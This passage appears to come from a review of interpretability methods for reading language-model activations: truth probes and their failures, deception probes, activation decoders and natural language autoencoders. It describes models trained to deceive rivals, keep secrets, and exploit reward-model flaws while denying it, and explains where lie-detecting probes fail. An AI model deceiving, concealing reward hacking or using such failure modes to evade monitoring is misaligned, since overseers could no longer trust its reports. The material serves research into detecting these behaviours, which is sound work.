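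Both texts in a pair end in the same random word, so a probe for the word alone would give them equal scores and have a high loss. The probe must have found a combination, such as "positive with Banana or negative with Shed". A network's activations evidently contain many such combinations, and some are easier to find than the one a researcher wants.

A more realistic version replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert on film reviews. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Exactly one of the two possible answers agrees with Alice, so "agrees with Alice" is as consistent a property as "is true". Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice, rather than representing her opinion.

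Another experiment avoided this shortcut by never stating Alice's opinion about the text to be classified. The task was to identify a text's topic, and in the worked examples Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods, which look for the main direction of variation or for two clusters, were mostly unaffected.

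Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist even if researchers add more logical requirements. A language model has to predict what many different people would write, so it probably has features for what those people believe. Most people also reject the negation of what they believe, and no consistency requirement can separate their beliefs from the model's own knowledge. Burns had suggested that there would be few enough such features for a researcher to list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model could have useful features for the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and well-known people.

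CCS also made largely the same predictions as the method that finds the main direction of variation, which does not use consistency. Most of CCS's success may therefore come from comparing "Yes" and "No" texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) added a clustering step that removes other prominent features before the search. This could help with distractions like "Banana", but it does not show whose beliefs the remaining features represent.

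### Negated statements

Training with labels would have solved the "Banana" problem, because the word was unrelated to whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe with labels, and it worked well in all their experiments. But labels help only against features that vary independently of truth in the training data.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this with a type of labelled probe that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced earlier that year. The probes learned from true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on activations from LLaMA-30B and tested them on subjects missing from the training data, where they did fairly well. Then they negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit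 the sun". These are the accuracies at layer 56 of 60:

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Negated | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Negated, after further training | 56.8% | 62.9% |

Across three layers and both subjects, five of the six accuracies on negated statements were below the 50% or so expected from guessing. The further training, which included the original versions of the test statements and several hundred negated statements about the other subject, raised accuracy only slightly above chance.

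A probe that measured how well "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together would do well on the original statements and badly on the negated ones. If it ignored "not" completely, its accuracy would fall from 82.1% to about 18% on the negated statements. The actual accuracy of 37.3% suggests that the probe responded to negation, but far too weakly.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce a better probe, but they doubt that this would solve the general problem, because a probe can always fail on some kind of sentence missing from its training data. Jayabahu cites evidence that negated examples help. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in 2024 that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a feature that depends on negation, and that adding negated statements separates the two.

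#### A version of CCS that tests for negation

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, built negation into an evaluation of CCS. They paired harmful statements with safe ones and added "Yes" and "No" to each, which gives four texts per pair. If the probe agrees with "Women are effective leaders in many fields", it should reject "Women are too emotional to lead". One of their measures is the contradiction index:

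CI = safe_yes × harmful_yes + safe_no × harmful_no

Each term is the probe's score for one of the four texts. Suppose the probe gives 0.92 to the safe statement with "Yes" and 0.14 to the harmful one with "Yes", and gives 0.08 and 0.86 to the "No" versions. The index is then (0.92 × 0.14) + (0.08 × 0.86) = 0.20. If the "Yes" versions of both statements score high, at 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77. A second measure, polar consistency, compares scores that should match, such as the scores for agreeing with the safe statement and for rejecting the harmful one.

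The researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" to check that the probe was responding to the word's meaning. In the larger of their 16 models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average and polar consistency by 0.27. Switching between negated pairs and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.07 and 0.03, respectively. "Not" was about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so a probe that only detected the word would have separated the two barely better than chance.

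In these models, the probe took account of negation, at least in the layers where it worked. It reached 75% accuracy in only 28% of the larger models' layers and 1.6% of the smaller models'. Sadiekh and colleagues describe the results in terms of a model's beliefs, but the statements they used differ in harmfulness as well as truth, so a probe that detected whether a statement was socially acceptable could have scored just as well. Farquhar and colleagues' objection also applies, because the probe is trained with the same loss.

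### When two labels are identical in training

In other cases, the competing property is the answer the model is supposed to give, rather than a feature of the wording. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines this problem in research on deception, where probes can score far below 0.5 on models that deceive. It cites two 2026 studies with AUROCs of about 0.37, one after reinforcement learning and the other with prompts that asked for deception. Such low scores do not necessarily mean that the models had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

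Jayabahu shows that the training labels can produce the same result on their own. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. It should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. The model answers with a letter, and the prompt assigns letters to the two values anew on each trial. In the example below, the secret bit is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1:

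| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Place of the prescribed letter in the alphabet (0 = first of the two) | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Model's actual answer | depends on the model | depends on the model |

When an ally asks, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so labeling ally trials by either one produces the same labels and therefore the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally trials can't resolve it, however accurate the probe is on them.

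When a rival asks, the two labels are always opposites. Any pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly by the true bit is in the wrong order by the prescribed answer, and the reverse. The two AUROCs must therefore add up to one:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

A "truth probe" with an AUROC of 0.1 on rival trials has an AUROC of 0.9 as a probe for the prescribed answer. Reversing its scores would also rank the trials by truth with an AUROC of 0.9, so the low score doesn't show that the activations have lost information about the truth.

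The model answers with a randomly assigned letter instead of the digit itself. If it answered with the digit, the word it was about to output would be a third label, identical to the other two on ally trials. Because the code matching letters to digits changes, a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

#### Fitting the probe on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until the model deceived the rival on every test trial. Over three training runs, a final-layer probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for predicting the true bit on rival trials. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, labeled with the true bit, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

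The true bit was therefore still decodable. The probe couldn't have worked out the bit from the prescribed answer and the asker's role, because the bit is 1 when an ally should hear 1 or a rival should hear 0, and no weighted sum of answer and role fits that rule.

The comparison is uneven because the mixed probe was trained on 700 trials and the ally probe on about 350, and only the mixed probe's training set included rival trials. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers of trials. More ally trials probably wouldn't have helped much, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 has a very strong signal and ranks nearly every pair backwards. But the experiment doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

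A probe with this ambiguity doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. Two models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Their ally probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit on rival trials. In several of the models where the final-layer probe did reverse, an ally probe at an earlier layer still ranked the rival trials perfectly. Mallen and colleagues' probes were also more reliable at middle layers.

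The more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. The mixed probe could read the bit perfectly by layer 4, so it may have found only a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit. For example, one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In a version of Gemma that followed an instruction to deceive, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it was reading the result of a computation. But none of the models that had to infer the bit deceived reliably, and three attempts to train one to do so by reinforcement learning failed.

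Mixed fitting also requires rival trials with known answers. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving would have no such trials, and the study includes no method for identifying a truth probe without them.

#### Instructions to lie as labels for lying

A related ambiguity affects probes that learn to distinguish honest instructions from dishonest ones, such as those the blue team used in the auditing game. The training label records what the prompt asked for, which matches whether the model lied only if the model always complied. With equal numbers of both instructions, the two labels agree at the rate

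agreement = ½ × [(1 − lies under honest instructions) + lies under dishonest instructions]

If a model lies 10% of the time under honest instructions and 70% under dishonest ones, and each instruction is used equally often, the instruction matches whether the model lied in only 80% of trials. In one of Jayabahu's controls, probes trained on instruction labels could distinguish the instructions even while the model processed responses that made no claim about the bit. A high AUROC for distinguishing the instructions is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects lies.

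### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare probe scores across prompts, models or stages of training. They can refit the probe for each condition, or fit it once and apply that "frozen" probe to all of them. Jayabahu found that this choice can reverse the conclusion.

The experiment used 15 versions of the system prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. Separate probes fitted on each version's ally trials had AUROCs for the true bit between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, as if some wordings made the model hide the truth. But a single probe, fitted on one version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14.

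The probes differed most on one prompt, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had been perfectly accurate on that prompt's held-out ally trials, so testing them on more examples of the kind used in training would not have distinguished them.

Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread. Under two of the prompts, the model deceived rivals on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Many directions can separate ally trials perfectly, and small changes in the activations may make the fitting procedure choose a different one. Jayabahu cites Natarajan and colleagues, who attribute 70.6% of the variance in their deception probes' AUROC to the pair of prompts used for fitting.

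A frozen probe can miss information that has moved to another direction. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the game with a stated bit to the one with an inferred bit, its AUROC fell to as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the second game reached 1.000. However, a refitted probe can end up measuring a different property, so Jayabahu recommends reporting both results before attributing a difference to the model.

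### What the standard checks rule out

#### Random labels

One worry is that a probe has memorized its examples, so that its accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity more than the content of the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They studied probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. The difference in accuracy between the real task and the control is the probe's selectivity:

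| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP's high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar, since the same probe could learn random tags almost as well. Reducing the probe to ten hidden units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may do better partly because it makes individual words easier to identify.

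This control works because the same words occur in the training and test data. In a typical truth dataset, each statement occurs once, so a probe trained on random labels would do no better than chance on new statements, however much it had memorized. The random labels need to be assigned according to something that recurs, such as the subject, the template or the position in the text.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted this method for probes that predict whether inserting an activation from a chain of thought into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain do so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how far along the chain an activation came from. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position,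 so that a probe could still learn which positions usually worked but not which activations did. All 50 main probes outperformed the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Selectivity isn't always a reliable guide to which probe is best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored well on random part-of-speech tags (74.5%), which made it look like the least selective of those compared. Another test in the same study ranked it as the most selective. The random tags depend on which word is present, and the activations contain that information, so a probe may score well partly because it reads the activations well.

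Random labels cannot detect perfect aliasing either. A probe that follows the prescribed answer would do badly on random labels and well on the real ones, so its selectivity would be high. The control rules out memorization, but not the possibility that the probe is reading a different property encoded in the activations.

#### Whole groups held out

A random split can overstate how well a probe generalizes if near-copies of an item appear in both the training and test data. Researchers therefore often keep all versions of an item on the same side of the split, or reserve a whole subject or template for testing. Villuri and colleagues held out each logical structure in turn for this reason. Jayabahu similarly fitted a probe on two of the four templates in which Gemma had to infer the bit, and it had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two.

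Testing a probe on a held-out group only checks whether it can handle the differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes passed this test on a new subject but failed on negated statements, because none of their training subjects contained many. Jayabahu's held-out templates required the same comparison of two quantities as the training templates, so they don't show that the probe would work on other inferences.

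Testing a probe on different wordings can show whether it depends on one template and how sensitive the method is to choices that should not matter. When Farquhar and colleagues applied unsupervised probes to questions about common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret the questions literally improved the probes' accuracy on Chinchilla. If the probes had been detecting the model's knowledge, the instruction should have made little difference. Without labels to compare the wordings, a researcher has no obvious way to choose between them.

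#### Misleading surface cues

A more demanding test uses items whose wording suggests the wrong label. For example, in *Structured but Silent*, Choo and colleagues trained probes to give each request three yes/no labels. The training and test data included groups of eight requests about the same scenario, one for each combination of labels. The researchers never split a group between training and test data, and reserved five domains for testing. This design makes it hard for a probe to succeed by associating, say, travel with bookings.

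They then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading cues. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the assistant needs to look up live data, but the answer is already in the request. These are the shares of requests on which all three labels were right, with the probe reading Llama-3.1-8B:

| Classifier | Main test | Misleading requests |
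|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Sequences of words and characters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The main test alone would have been weak evidence, because a classifier that only counts words and word pairs came within 11 percentage points of the probe. The probe beat that classifier by 22 points on the misleading requests. Probes on three other models scored between 58% and 62%.

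However, the probe also lost 34 points, so it was partly relying on the same cues. When the wording was misleading about the label being tested, the probe was still right 97% of the time about whether a request changes anything, but only 73% of the time about whether it needs outside information and 67% about whether it needs processing. The first label may be easier to read because it depends by definition on the explicit verbs in the request. For the other two, a result of 94% on ordinary requests considerably overstates how well the probe recognizes what the label is supposed to mean.

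The misleading requests are limited to cues that language models classify as misleading, because GPT-5 wrote them and Claude Sonnet 5 screened them. All eight combinations of labels also occurred in training, as Choo and colleagues acknowledge, so the test doesn't show whether a probe could handle a new combination.

### Truth across subjects and conversations

Recent studies find that whether a truth probe trained on one subject works on others depends on the task, the prompt and the reason the statement is false. If models had a single direction for truth, the probe should work on every subject.

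*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on true and false arithmetic statements and tested them on factual recall. With no instructions in the prompt, a probe trained on one arithmetic task had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual tasks, while a probe trained on another transferred poorly. When the prompt told the model to judge whether statements were true, the first probe's score rose to 1.00 and the second's to 0.96. Control prompts indicated that the extra words alone did not cause the increase. The model may not fully assess a statement unless the prompt calls for it. On harder tasks the probes still failed to transfer, which the paper attributes to true and false statements being mixed together in the activations.

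*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes across several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. They did not detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, or what the study calls "expectation-inverted" lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, meaning it usually ranked false statements above true ones. This resembles the behavior of a probe that had learned the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game, though the study doesn't establish that such learning caused the reversal.

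A probe trained on all of these datasets at once did well on every one, so some direction tracks truth across all of them, but examples from a single dataset were not enough to find it. This is the same remedy as mixed fitting, with the same drawback that it requires labelled examples of the lies a researcher hopes to detect. Probes also transferred better between sycophantic lies and ordinary truths in base models than in chat models. The training that turns a base model into a chat model may therefore make sycophancy harder to detect with a general truth probe.

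A probe that works across subjects may still stop working during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) followed directions that separated factual from non-factual statements as conversations went on. Information that a model represented as factual at the start could later be represented as non-factual, and vice versa. This happened with information relevant to the conversation, while representations of generic facts mostly stayed the same. Such a direction might measure what counts as true within the conversation, much as some CCS probes tracked Alice's opinion. Retesting the probe on generic facts such as "Paris is in France" would not be enough to monitor long conversations, because the probe could still classify those facts correctly after its classifications of statements about the subject under discussion had reversed.

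## Decoders that describe activations in words

A probe can detect only the property that its training labels mark. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Korean or Arabic. A probe for whether the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker would have helped to explain this, but nobody had a reason to train one.

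Researchers have looked for ways to turn activations into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the last layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training, but it produces only single tokens. Other methods use a second language model, the decoder, to read the activation and write about it in sentences. The decoder is usually a copy of the model under study, called the target.

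### Patching an activation into another run

Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, use a decoder without training it. Suppose a researcher wants to know what the target's activation encodes at the word "Italy" in a sentence about the World Cup. The researcher saves that activation and runs the decoder on the prompt "The official currency of X". At X, the software replaces the decoder's activation with the saved one. If the decoder continues with "is the euro", it has evidently recovered "Italy" from the saved activation.

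The researcher still chooses the question, but can change it by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting a new set of labelled examples.

The method works only if the decoder can use an activation from a different place in the network. An activation from a middle layer is quite unlike the input that an early layer normally receives. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) calls the untrained methods brittle for this reason.

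### Training the decoder on questions and answers

Pan and colleagues instead trained a decoder to answer questions about activations. To create the training data, they gave the target an instruction followed by an ordinary request, such as "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?" Another language model then wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour. The answer to "What is the model's goal?" might be "To sail the Seven Seas." The dataset had 16,732 examples. The decoder received the target's activations and a question, and training raised the probability that the decoder gave to the correct answer.

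The decoder could have succeeded just by reading the word "pirate" from the activations at that word's position. To prevent this, the researchers supplied only the activations from "What color is the sky?" in some examples. Attention has carried information about the instruction into these later positions, so the decoder has to learn to find it there.

In one of their tests, they hid the instruction that told the target, Llama-3-8B, to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. None of these scientists appeared in the decoder's training. Using only activations from the user's messages, the decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the text of the whole conversation. In one conversation, the target's answers fitted both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, who had each worked on codes, but the decoder's description pointed to Shannon.

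This shows that activations can contain information missing from the visible conversation. But the decoder recovered a hidden instruction that was in the target's input, rather than something the target had learned or inferred.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples. They added yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a review was positive, and a task in which the decoder predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the place an activation came from. The prediction task needs no labels, so examples can come from any text.

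Their decoder adds each saved activation, v, to its own activation, h, at a placeholder token:

h_new = h + |h| × v / |v|

The bars denote a vector's magnitude. If h has magnitude 10 and v has magnitude 200, the formula scales v down to magnitude 10 before adding it. One decoder can therefore read activations of very different magnitudes, including the difference between two models' activations.

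Karvonen and colleagues warn that their decoders often guess wrongly and were not trained to express uncertainty. The wording of a question also affects the answer. Simple rewordings changed the scores by about ten percentage points for similar decoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for Opus 4.6. One decoder, when asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave an unrelated, made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

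### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, does without the question. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which has only the description, tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one, h′:

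loss = average of |h − h′|²

The reconstructor learns to bring its output closer to the original activation. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its description leads to a closer reconstruction. Neither requires labels for what the activation contains.

To report how well this works, the researchers compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

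fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance from the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out a substantial part of what distinguishes one activation from another.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning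 of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than details, and that statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, although the reconstructions improved.

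A false detail may survive because it helps the reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that training favours any description the reconstructor can use to reduce the error. For example, if the verbalizer always named the same king, a king the text didn't mention, when it read an activation about the Joseon dynasty, his name would work well as a label for the dynasty.

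Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions could pick out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than the decoder. A description can therefore identify an activation precisely and still be a poor guide to the property a researcher cares about.

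An unreliable description can be useful if there is another way to check the idea it suggests. For the Russian answers, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

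### Secret-keeping models

To find out how well different methods recover something a model withholds, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep secrets. The idea resembles that of password-locked models, but these models hide a piece of information instead of a skill. There were three kinds of secret:

| Secret | Model | How the model uses it |
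|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | gives hints about the word but never writes it |
| An encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish | Llama 3.3 70B | follows the instruction without revealing it |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | gives advice that fits the gender but denies knowing it |

The encoded instruction is in the prompt, written in Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The other two secrets appear in neither the prompt nor the training data. The model has to infer the word from example hints, and the gender from example answers that fit only men or only women. The researchers confirmed that the models had learned their secrets. For example, when they let the first model give hints about any word, it consistently chose the secret one.

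A smaller language model then acted as the auditor, guessing the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one method. It had one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction. The baseline was its success rate with the exchange alone.

Some methods needed no access to activations. These relied on prompts that lead a model to continue a text in which the secret would naturally come next, on long prompts full of examples, or on more random sampling. The methods with access included the logit lens, a similar comparison between activations and the model's input tokens, and random noise added to the activations to disrupt the secrecy. Another used sparse autoencoders, and ranked their features by

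score = average strength × log(1 / d)

where d is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. With natural logarithms, a feature active on half of all tokens has its strength multiplied by 0.69, and one active on a thousandth of them by 6.9. The ranking therefore favours features that are unusual for the text.

On ordinary requests, reading the activations helped the auditor in most settings. The same information from the original models, which had no secret, gave almost no help except with the encoded instruction, because Llama could already decode some Base64. Lists of tokens from the activations were more useful than written descriptions of the sparse autoencoder's features.

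The comparison with prompting used a second set of exchanges, in which the user asked for the secret directly. For the encoded instruction and the user's gender, the best prompting methods succeeded more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders beat the baseline but did less well than prompting. For the secret word, almost no method worked on its own, though prompting still did best.

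Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the activation methods are weak because a model can refuse to reveal a word without retrieving it, so the word may be absent from the activations during the refusal. Prompts that lead the model to continue towards the secret make it retrieve the word first.

Reading the activations looked much more effective in an earlier draft of the study. The researchers had not yet mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for the word and gender models, so training left traces of the secret throughout the activations. These traces made the methods unrealistically effective at finding the word. In the final version, the training data contained ten times as many unrelated examples as examples involving the secret.

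Karvonen and colleagues tested their decoders on these models by asking directly about the secret. The decoders named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the encoded instruction, the decoders scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The decoders matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three secrets. The exception was presumably the instruction, on which prompting had scored above 90%.

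Although 21% is low, it is good evidence that the decoder read something from the activations. The researchers had trained the decoder on the original Gemma model, so it could not have learned the secret word during training, and the target's replies did not reveal the word.

### Training the model to report on itself

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that makes the model review its own answers, instead of using a separate decoder. The adapter is off while the model answers, so training it cannot change how the model answers users. The researchers then switch it on, and the model writes a review ending in a verdict of pass or fail.

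They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional flaws in the system that rewards a model's answers, and never to admit doing so. The flaws were attributed to an invented Oxford study. One was a preference for answers that give a country's population in brackets. In the table, a "biased" answer is one that exploits a flaw.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
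|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The same, with the adapter on only after the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The adapter's training data contained none of the fictional flaws, but the reviews often described the right one, and many mentioned the Oxford study. A reviewer could not have worked this out from the answer alone, so the training must have given access to something the model had learned and was concealing.

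However, the 96.6% reflects training as a reviewer as well as hidden knowledge. Ordinary Llama caught 46.1% of the biased answers from the text without such training, and might have caught many more with it. Dietz and colleagues did not train an adapter for ordinary Llama in the same way, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from better reviewing and how much from hidden knowledge. For each setting, they also report the result from the best of two to four review instructions.

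In the most accurate version, the adapter is on while the model processes the whole conversation again, so the reviewer works from activations that differ from those the model produced when it wrote the answer. The version that preserves the original activations averaged 84.8%. The experiment is better evidence that the model's weights contain knowledge of the flaws than that a reviewer can report what the model was computing at the time.

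In a smaller experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the researchers estimated how much a reviewer depends on self-knowledge. They swapped system prompts, so that an answer written under a prompt encouraging flattery, for example, appeared after a neutral one. This reduced the reviewer's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points when Gemma was reviewing its own answers. It cost only 4.5 points when the researchers trained and tested the reviewer on answers from Qwen, another model, because Gemma had no knowledge of how Qwen had arrived at them. They attribute the difference to self-knowledge:

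9.2 − 4.5 = 4.7 percentage points

This would mean that self-knowledge and superficial cues contributed about equally. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the system prompts revealed as much about Qwen's answers as about Gemma's.

A reviewer based on Qwen3-14B was right 90.6% of the time on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. But the method was very poor at spotting invented statistics unless the researchers trained it on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may produce such numbers without representing them as false, in which case a reviewer would have nothing to report.

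### Whose knowledge the decoder reports

The main objection to decoders is that they are language models with knowledge of their own. If a decoder reads "Italy" from an activation, it can write "euro" even if the target model never learned Italy's currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much of the decoders' success comes from the decoders' own knowledge.

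They first left out the activations. An ordinary model received the target's input and the question as text, on the same kinds of factual questions that earlier studies had used to demonstrate decoders. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained as in LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
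| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Reading the activations gave no advantage over reading the text. Patchscopes did badly even though the researchers patched the activation into every layer of the decoder in turn and counted the answer as correct if it appeared in any output.

The result changes what we can conclude from an experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which a decoder beat linear probes by an average of 32 percentage points on such questions. A probe has to be trained on examples to match activations to currencies, but a decoder only has to identify the country from the activation, because its weights already encode countries' currencies.

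Li and colleagues next checked whether a decoder could recover the target model's input text from the activations. They trained a separate model to rebuild that text, then gave the result to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. The Llama model answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for the decoder, and 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, compared with 84%. So a decoder could get most of these answers by recovering the input and then using its own knowledge.

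A third experiment gave the target knowledge that the decoder lacked. The researchers invented people with favourite foods, countries of origin and other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and attributes. These are the shares of correct answers about a person's country:

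| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Everything made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With shuffled attributes, the decoder's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned. The decoder seems to have identified the name and guessed the attributes from it, so the 0.72 in the first row is misleading on its own.

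The researchers also did the reverse, teaching the decoder about made-up people unknown to the target. A decoder that described only the target's knowledge would have scored zero, but the trained decoder was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing may explain the lower scores, but it is less likely to explain the highest ones.

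These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly tested factual questions. A low score on the shuffled people may also mean that the activations never contained the attribute. Karvonen and colleagues point out that models trained on such biographies answer open questions about them more than 80% of the time but do barely better than chance on yes/no versions, so the knowledge seems fragile.

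On their own set of shuffled people, their decoders answered correctly about 14% of the time for three open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained decoder scored about 5% on the open-weight models. The trained decoders had never seen the biographies either, so better training evidently lets a decoder recover some of the target's own knowledge from its activations, though not much yet.

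A fair benchmark would therefore test the decoder on facts that the target has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues suggest training the facts into the target, or using events from after the decoder's training data ended. They also suggest questions that the two models answer differently when given the same text. If the decoder switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, that is evidence that it is reading them. The benchmark should also include text-only and rebuilt-text comparisons, and a probe to check whether the activations contain the information.

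*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for attributes that help a model predict the next word but it is unlikely to have learned to mention, such as the native language of an essay's author. This test comes closer to measuring unspoken knowledge than questions about currencies do. A text-only comparison is still important, because a decoder that recovered some of the author's phrasing could guess the native language from that phrasing.

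### Signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test

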